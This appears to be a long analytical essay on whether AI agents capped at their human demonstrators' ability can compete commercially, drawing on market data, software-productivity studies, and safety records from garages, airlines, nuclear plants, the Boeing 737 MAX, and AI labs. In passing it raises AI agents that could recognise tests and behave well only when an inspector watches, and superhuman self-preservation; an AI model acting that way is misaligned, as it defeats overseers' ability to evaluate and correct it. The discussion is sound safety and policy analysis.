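### How an imitator could surpass every human

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that imitation would keep an AI at the human level. Michael Cohen also helped design the pessimistic agent.

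Their first reason is that developers train AI on almost everything people have written, so it can plan with a wider range of knowledge than any person has. It can also use tools, write new ones and run them on many machines. Search is one such tool, and the Go ratings show how much it can improve a network's play. The AI also works faster than people.

Copying may matter even more. Millions of copies of an imitator could exchange information far faster than people can speak or write, and they would have fewer problems coordinating than people do. Bengio and colleagues think copying alone might take it past human ability.

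This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and some parts are better supported than others. Evidence from chess supports the claim about many demonstrators, and evidence from Go supports the claim about search. Speed and copying clearly let an imitator do more work, but it is less clear that they would lead it to an idea no demonstrator would have had.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest that the limit for a model that predicts only humans might be whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. For the software firm, five years of work by an ideal team, delivered in a week, would be far more valuable than another copy of its best engineer. But Hubinger and colleagues also see a serious handicap, which is that an imitator may divide a problem into parts that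 suit a person even when other parts would suit the model better.

### Stronger imitators and the case for safety

The changes that would make a capped agent more competitive also weaken the reasons to think it safe. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are probably safe partly because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. But no human has had a million fast copies of themselves, so human history is much weaker evidence of what such a group could do. Their other reason, that very few people would accept human extinction, is still relevant, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained on all kinds of writing can imitate malicious people too, and that even an ordinary instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in something with superhuman abilities.

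Lowering the temperature also makes an imitator less faithful to its demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator would choose the likeliest action two times in three at each of 40 steps. An imitator at a temperature near 0 chooses it every time, so it produces a sequence of individually ordinary actions that the demonstrator would produce about once in 11 million attempts. The safety proof for the imitator that asks for help would no longer apply, because it requires that the imitator never give an action more probability than the demonstrator would.

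Hubinger and colleagues warn that an imitator asked for unusually good reasoning may start to predict what an advanced, possibly malign AI would write. DeepSeek made smaller models much better at reasoning by training them on its stronger model's reasoning. A firm could raise its agent's cap this way, with a stronger AI as the demonstrator, but it would first need to know that the stronger AI was safe, in which case it could use that AI directly.

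Some gains carry more risk than others. The safety argument mostly holds for copies that work separately on ordinary jobs and take only steps their engineer would take. A majority choice may even cause fewer everyday accidents than any single engineer would. The argument is much weaker for copies that pool their work or search for whatever gets the best result.

### The gap in late 2026

The gap is widest for problems that no human has solved, since nobody can demonstrate the answer. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. An agent capped at its demonstrators' ability might find such a proof through a long search, taking only steps a mathematician would take, but nobody has shown that it could.

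Uncapped agents are also ahead at improving work that a computer can score. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing AI experiments. Each of its eight tasks has an open-ended goal, such as choosing better training data. The model or human under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, and the same AI programmer runs everyone's experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

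Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, which is like reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for six more months, an agent capped at the experts' level would need about nine times as much computing as its best rival for the same result. Models' final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

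A capped agent might be able to match part of this advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new components in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. The more efficient runs mostly combined known methods, which an imitator of many experts might also learn to do. The tasks also overstate the models' advantage, because they provide quick, clear scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had been able to see their scores, and the drop was not statistically significant.

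People are still better than models at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment that found no sign of agents choosing the research direction or deciding how to spend money at any of four leading AI labs.

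| Kind of task | Best uncapped agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Problems no human has solved | Solve some, including 2 of 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* |
| Go | Win almost every game |
| Improving scientific programs | Better on 86 of 100 tasks |
| Designing AI experiments with clear scores | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Theoretical physics calculations | 49 of 50 correct, at far lower cost than an expert's day |
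| Judging AI safety proposals | Worse: 60% agreement against 77% |

A single job can include several of these kinds of work. If the software firm wants its payments program to run faster, a computer can time each version, and an uncapped agent may find improvements that no engineer would have tried. There is no quick score to train on for deciding which product to build next, so an agent that had learned from the firm's best manager might be as useful as an uncapped one.

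## What buyers pay for more capable models

A gap in ability hurts sales of capped agents only if buyers will pay for the difference. Capped agents are not yet on sale, but many firms have chosen between the best AI models and cheaper, slightly weaker ones. Most of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model. Several companies often sell access to the same open model and compete on price. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only from their makers and a few partners.

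*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot easily train for.

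### Most of the use, little of the money

Developers can use hundreds of models through the marketplace OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens (the fragments of text by which sellers charge) in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Buyers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, which included the best ones. These shares imply that buyers paid about eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

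Other data give different shares. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models processed 56% of the tokens passing through a similar service run by the web company Vercel in August 2026. Large firms seem to spend much less on them. *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), a survey by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, covered almost 400 people in charge of AI at American companies. Open models received only 4% of their spending on models, according to the Chinese news report *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A share of spending understates use, however. If open models cost a tenth as much per token, 4% of the money buys about 29% of the tokens.

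Open models have a smaller share of usage than price alone would suggest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined prices and usage from OpenRouter with records of individual firms' use of Microsoft's Azure service, and matched the models to a 0-to-100 index of ability. At the same score, an open model cost about 87% less than a closed one. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 peaked at about 45% in August and fell to 25% by December.

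Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The tests may miss real differences in ability, or buyers may value open models less because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or poorer customer support. In either case, a capped agent that matched its rivals' test scores might still lose customers to them. A new design from an unfamiliar company would also have to earn buyers' trust.

Ability also explains little of the variation in what sellers charge. Among 152 models, the score on the index by itself accounted for only a tenth of the variation in log prices. Each extra point went with a price about 3.9% higher, and a ten-point lead went with a price about 48% higher.

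### How buyers respond to prices and new releases

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it using open models that different companies host at different prices. They compared the hosts' daily token sales, allowing for differences in speed and in how much text each host accepts at once. Their two main estimates are −1.08 and −1.11. At −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue.

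That is a weak response for sellers of an identical product, and part of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses hosts partly on price when users don't choose one. Demand for AI as a whole should respond even less in the short run, because some of a cheaper host's new customers come from other hosts. The maker of a capped agent therefore couldn't count on price cuts to win much business quickly. Demand may respond more over a longer period. On OpenRouter, the average price fell 84% between January and November 2026, while paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. Models also improved during those months, so the lower price can't explain all of the growth.

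These elasticities don't show how much demand falls when a model is weaker, because every host sells the same model. The closest evidence comes from new releases. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that usage of a new model rises fast and settles within weeks. Some releases mainly took users from existing models, while others mainly brought in new usage.

Demirer and colleagues later examined several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about as many tokens as the new model gained, while rival companies' models lost little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was well short of the best models in ability, but it was fast and cheap and became popular. It seems to have added to total use without drawing customers from its rivals. So a stronger model can quickly displace its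 predecessor, but a weaker one can also find buyers if it offers something else they want. Because the study compares usage before and after each release, other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

Buyers can also split their work among models, using the best one only where they need it. By mid-2025, just over half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most of the others still gave over 90% of their work to one model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than choosing a model for each task.

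### The work that goes to cheaper models

In late 2025, the models used on OpenRouter had an average score of 51 for programming, 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. At least 90% of all tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less, although the best available model scored over 70. So for most work, buyers had already decided that the best model wasn't worth its price.

By 2026 some firms were choosing models to suit the work. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese open models the default for its engineers and moved routine jobs such as code review and summarising documents to them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Coinbase's AI spending fell by almost half. Lindy, a start-up, had been paying more each month for Claude than for its 25 employees. It switched to DeepSeek's V4 and cut the cost of running its models by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly longer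 delays.

Telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. Vinay Kuruvila, technology chief of the dating app Tinder, thinks today's best closed models are capable enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Once a cheaper model can do those tasks equally well, Tinder will have little reason to pay for anything better.

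Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sorts the work differently, by how long it would take a skilled person. The length of the longest tasks that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. In September 2026 Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, judged that either kind was adequate for tasks of under eight hours, but that only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours.

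This evidence suggests a sizeable market for an agent that is good but not the best. But these firms switched models to save money, and none gave up ability in return for safety. Open models are uncapped too, and a capped agent might be safer but no cheaper. The evidence therefore helps estimate two terms in the buyer's break-even condition, the value of extra performance and the difference in price, but not how much buyers would pay to avoid accidents.

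### More code, but not much more software

Extra ability is worth less when something else limits the final result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and hand in finished changes. Together, these tools raised commits (saved sets of related changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (versions made ready for users) by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and the supervised agents by 20%. Those two gains account for the whole increase, so the agents that worked alone seem to have added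 little to releases.

The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They model software as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with more effort. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A and nothing else changes, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

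Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. At σ = 0 it can't replace any, so the scarcer input sets the limit. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. With an invented value of 0.5 for θ, more code leads to the following gains at the next stage:

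| Code written | Increase in the next stage's output |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 21% |
| Four times as much | 25% |
| Ten times as much | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

Suppose a capped agent doubles the amount of code that the software firm from the earlier examples can write, and an uncapped one quadruples it. The firm would get only about 3% more code through its reviewers with the uncapped agent than with the capped one. With several such stages before release, the difference would shrink further. The firm might gain more from an agent whose code takes less time to review, and a capped agent's code could be faster to review if it resembles what the firm's own engineers write.

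Customers can also be a bottleneck. The researchers tracked four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions and found that the number of new products rose, but total use of new products in their first three months did not. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or users were slow to find them.

As a defence of the cap, this argument depends on people remaining in charge of the later stages. An uncapped agent good enough to take over review and release would remove the bottleneck, and the firm would then benefit fully from its greater ability. The model also treats ability as a way to produce more code. If the firm needs an algorithm that no engineer has thought of, reviewers may need only an afternoon to check it, and the uncapped agent keeps almost all of its advantage. The study covers public GitHub projects, not software that companies build for internal use, and its measures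 of quality are indirect.

### Where being slightly better takes most of the reward

A translation that is 95% as good as the best is usually worth nearly as much to the person reading it. In a contest, an agent that is 95% as good as its rival may earn nothing. Economists often describe contests with a formula in which an agent's chance of beating one rival is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + rᵏ)

The agents' performance levels are p and r, and k sets how strongly the contest rewards a small lead. Setting k = 1 gives Jensen and colleagues' rule for winning.

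| | Chance against a slightly better rival (p is 90% of r) | Chance against a rival twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 47% | 33% |
| k = 5 | 37% | 3% |
| k = 20 | 11% | Almost none |

Financial trading has a high k. When two programs detect the same mispriced share, the first to place an order takes the profit. A firm whose agent is slightly slower or less accurate than its rivals' may do the same work and earn very little, so trading firms would be among the last to accept a cap on their agents' ability.

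Much research works the same way, because the first team to prove a theorem or patent a drug gets most of the credit or the income. This may affect which agents developers choose to build. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that to justify the prices investors paid earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion after ten years, depending on profit margins and the return investors require. Selling access to models might be enough, but only under demanding conditions. Peterson also finds signs that the companies want a share of what their models help to create. For example, OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing and payment by results, and an AI company might collect royalties on a drug. The terms of most such deals aren't public. A developer that earned royalties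 would profit from making the first discovery even if most of its ordinary customers were content with an older model.

Cyber security belongs partly in each group. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users to produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are most valuable before users get the update, so speed matters to both sides, but the attacker didn't need the best model. A defender has a harder job because it must stop whatever the strongest attacker finds. If attackers use uncapped agents, a bank whose capped agent knows only its engineers' methods may miss an attack that no engineer would have thought of.

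Prices on OpenRouter fit this division only loosely. In late 2025 buyers paid the most, $1.40 per million input tokens, for help with search engine optimisation, where websites compete for the top few places in search results. They paid $0.17 for translation and about the same, $0.16, for legal work, although legal mistakes can be expensive and a lawsuit has a winner and a loser.

| Kind of market | Examples | Likely effect of a modest gap in ability |
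|---|---|---|
| The result only has to be good enough | Translation, summaries, routine code review | Small, and a lower price can make up for it |
| People or later stages limit the result | Most software development | Small until AI takes over those stages |
| The best or first competitor takes most of the reward | Trading, drug discovery, some cyber security | Large, and a lower price helps little |

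### Lagging behind and standing still

Open models are a poor guide to a capped agent's long-term prospects, because open models keep improving. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed, but a better open model will presumably shorten the lag again. A capped agent's lag would grow by a day every day once rivals had overtaken its demonstrators, unless its owner found a better demonstrator. A firm with a capped agent might therefore never get today's best abilities, which a firm that uses open models can expect within a few months.

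An old model that stays on sale is a closer match to a capped agent, and buyers abandon old models quickly. The ten models that handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 had all come out since February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the most popular models early in the year, had almost no share by the end of it. These figures may exaggerate the danger to a capped agent, because the makers of closed models rarely cut the price of an old model and usually charge about the same for its successor, so their customers had little reason to stay.

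A capped agent could compete on price instead, but the price of any fixed level of ability falls very fast. Demirer and colleagues found that models as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices overall fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Uncapped models that match the demonstrators on a given task will therefore keep getting cheaper, while the wages of an engineer who answers an agent's questions will not fall in the same way.

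Buyers' expectations also rise. The median score of the models in use on OpenRouter rose from 30 to 44 during 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis conclude in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", as quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that open models make a task cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

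Some work changes more slowly. In late 2025 programmers and legal users were moving to new models quickly, but people who used AI for marketing or trivia had yet to adopt the latest version of their favourite model. An agent that already tells customers correctly when a parcel will arrive has little room to improve. Buyers could keep using a capped agent for that kind of work for years, provided it costs about as little to run as the uncapped models that can do the same job.

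## How competition has affected safety in established industries

The race models predict that firms will cut safety under pressure from rivals. Some older industries have decades of records on accidents, inspections and profits that can be used to check this. None of their firms had to choose between a capped agent and an uncapped one, so the records can test only the general claim that competition makes firms less careful.

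### Vehicle testers who pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the lost repair work can be worth far more than the test.

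Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, that rise means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

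Two comparisons make it unlikely that garages with more rivals passed more cars simply because cars in those areas were cleaner. First, some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. Second, extra rivals raised the pass rate for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer cars. The older cars are easier to cheat with, because a mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, which also resets its self-checks, and the rules allow two incomplete self-checks in older cars but only one in newer cars.

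New garages, which had few loyal customers and couldn't offer an introductory discount, responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. The fixed price probably makes leniency more important for garages than for firms in other industries. Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates without observing it. A theoretical paper, *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by moving into niches, but a garage that sells a standard test at a fixed price has few niches to move into.

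### Airlines and factories under financial pressure

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, using the formula:

expected accidents = D · exp(β · m + other factors)

D is the number of flights and m is the airline's operating margin (profit as a share of sales) in the previous year. The other factors include average flight length and the year. Rose estimated β at −0.97, so an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

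The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both. It was strongest among the smaller airlines, for which Rose estimated that a five-percentage-point fall in profit margin would increase accidents by about 15%. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised them more closely.

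Rose measured profit, which many things besides competition can reduce. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, which exposed them to far more competition, and the data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Market failures leave the mainstream carriers offering much the same level of safety, although in theory they should offer different levels to different passengers.

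According to Brigham Young University, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that an accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. Airlines were therefore least safe when they were close to their goal. Rose's formula cannot capture this pattern because it allows risk only to rise or only to fall as profit increases.

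Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar in workplace injury records. They compared firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had an injury rate roughly 12% higher, according to Magelssen (2017), along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The pressure came from investors, not rivals, and the comparison can't prove that chasing the forecast caused the injuries. Still, both studies suggest that managers neglect safety most when a small saving could decide whether they succeed. An AI developer slightly behind the leader in a race would be in much the same position.

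### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

Around 2000, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the reactors that utilities kept. For example, if dangerous events fell from ten a year to seven at the sold reactors and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer events a year.

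Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power became less common, as did fires and serious enforcement actions, and workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. In a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) cites separate research that found output also rose by 10 percentage points.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the data on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors of method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. They disagree about whether competition made the plants safer, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

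Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money when it stops. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown then costs the owner $14.4 million, before any repairs. Maintenance that prevents shutdowns is therefore worth paying for, and much of it also prevents accidents. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a related finding that coal plants in India had 25% fewer forced outages after states transferred them to self-managing companies, although this concerns reliability, not safety.

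The explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that plants whose operating licences took 1% longer to obtain had about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents. This fits the idea that strict scrutiny helps, though places with slow licensing may differ in other ways. Hausman also warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that the law limits owners' liability for one, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

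### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic congressional staff.

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning a new aircraft to replace its 737, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the old one. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing then decided to update the 737 instead. One analyst estimated that this would cost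 about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design. By August 2011 Boeing had commitments for 496 of the updated aircraft.

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions and put the aircraft at risk of a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

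Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. This goal affected several safety decisions. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed measure of airspeed because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. A few months later, employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing didn't change the design.

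In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the added power. Investigators couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also said he hadn't known that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds.

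On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a flight by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely, but the captain didn't record what they had done. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

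By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, more than two and a half times what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the crashes cost as much as it would make on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. Airlines lost money too. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAXs.

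Every aircraft already had a second sensor, and after the crashes Boeing planned to use both, so competition had not forced it to rely on one. But competition with Airbus gave Boeing a tight schedule and a reason to promise airlines little retraining, so employees had a motive to avoid anything that threatened either. Other causes contributed. Former employees told the investigators that Boeing had begun to put finance ahead of engineering after a merger in 1997, and there were allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. One case isn't enough to separate the effects of these causes, but the records show in unusual detail how commercial goals influenced particular safety decisions.

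### Why the results differ

Competition seems to do least harm when a firm soon pays for its own carelessness and an inspector can detect it.

| | Who can see the problem | Who bears the loss, and when | Can an inspector stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant with frequent faults | Owner and regulator | Owner, as soon as the plant stops | Yes |
| Garage that passes dirty cars | Mostly the garage | People who breathe the air, over years | Yes, but it rarely catches cheats |
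| Airline that cuts maintenance | Mostly the airline | Passengers and the airline, if there is an accident | Yes, with closer supervision of large airlines |
| Boeing with MCAS | A few employees | Passengers, then Boeing and airlines, years after the decisions | Yes, but it relied partly on Boeing's staff |

A regulator's power to close firms has little effect if its inspectors don't see what the firms do. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, equal to about 1.5% of the garages in Bennett and colleagues' study. The FAA let some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf, and in several cases they didn't pass on important information. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much of this work to industry.

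Boeing's $19 billion loss also shows that the prospect of a huge loss may not prevent an accident. A manager who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will give it little weight against a deadline next month. Customers didn't provide much protection either. Airlines wanted an aircraft that needed little retraining, and neither they nor their pilots knew enough about MCAS to object. In New York, many customers wanted the leniency that harmed everyone else.

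### Agents whose failures are rare and hurt outsiders

Everyday mistakes by an AI agent resemble faults at a nuclear plant because both can cost the company revenue. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer notices, loses money and can switch to another supplier. Competition should therefore push developers to prevent such failures, whether or not their agents are limited to their demonstrators' ability.

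A catastrophe that mostly harms outsiders meets none of these conditions. The developer may not know that its agent could cause one, the victims have no contract with the developer, and years might pass without an accident while the agent earns money every day. On this evidence, a firm under pressure from rivals would probably give little weight to the main advantage of a capped agent.

An inspector could give firms a stronger and more immediate reason to be careful by penalizing them for warning signs. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and earns $20 million a month, and its uncapped agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to its owners is $5 million a year. If an inspector would also suspend sales for a month after any serious near miss, and there is a 50% chance of one each year, the owners can expect to lose another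 $10 million a year, although the risk of disaster is the same.

Relying on near misses works only if they come before disasters and have the same causes. Hausman's study relies on a similar assumption, that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a large accident. That assumption is less reliable for AI agents, because capped agents are meant to prevent some failures that have never happened and that nobody has thought of. An agent that can recognise a test might also behave well whenever an inspector is watching.

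Firms in financial trouble may be the most likely to give up a cap. Smaller airlines had more accidents when their profits fell, and new garages, many of which soon closed, reacted most strongly to nearby rivals. If a firm's capped agent were losing customers to stronger rivals, the cap would be reducing the firm's profits, and removing it could look like the quickest way to recover.

By taking more care, the owners of nuclear plants could have fewer faults and sell more electricity, so competition gave them little reason to choose between safety and output. A firm that caps its agent at its demonstrators' ability does have to choose once rivals' agents surpass those demonstrators. Boeing's position was closer to that firm's, because some safer choices put its schedule or its promise to airlines at risk.

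Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same software, so a single flaw endangered the whole fleet. Regulators could ground the fleet within days of the second crash because they knew which aircraft were affected and who flew them. Copies of an AI agent also share their flaws, but if customers run the copies on their own computers, regulators may have no list of them and no way to stop them.

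## What AI developers have done under competition

Like Boeing, AI developers face conflicts between safety and schedule, and in 2025 and 2026 they sometimes favored one and sometimes the other. Some companies wrote exceptions for rivals into their safety rules, but also stopped training runs and delayed new models. These cases are evidence only of how much time, money or skill a developer will give up for safety during a race, because none involved a decision about whether to cap an agent at its demonstrators' ability.

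### Less time for testing

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), from the same month, says the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence". It adds that experts would still carry out deeper studies.

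A quicker test isn't always worse, since a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a week. But automated tests also help decide which models get a deeper study. Under OpenAI's rules, if a model stays below the warning levels on these tests, the company's safety committee may clear it with no further work. A danger the tests miss could then reach customers without any expert having looked for it.

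In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people could use the company's next model to help create biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only days from release and that Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its rivals. The model came out before the end of the month, so the warning can have delayed it by two weeks at most. That may have been long enough to fix the problem, but the safety team, much like Boeing's engineers, raised it when each extra day of work would hurt the company most.

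### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in one of these areas. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

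The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes an exception if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

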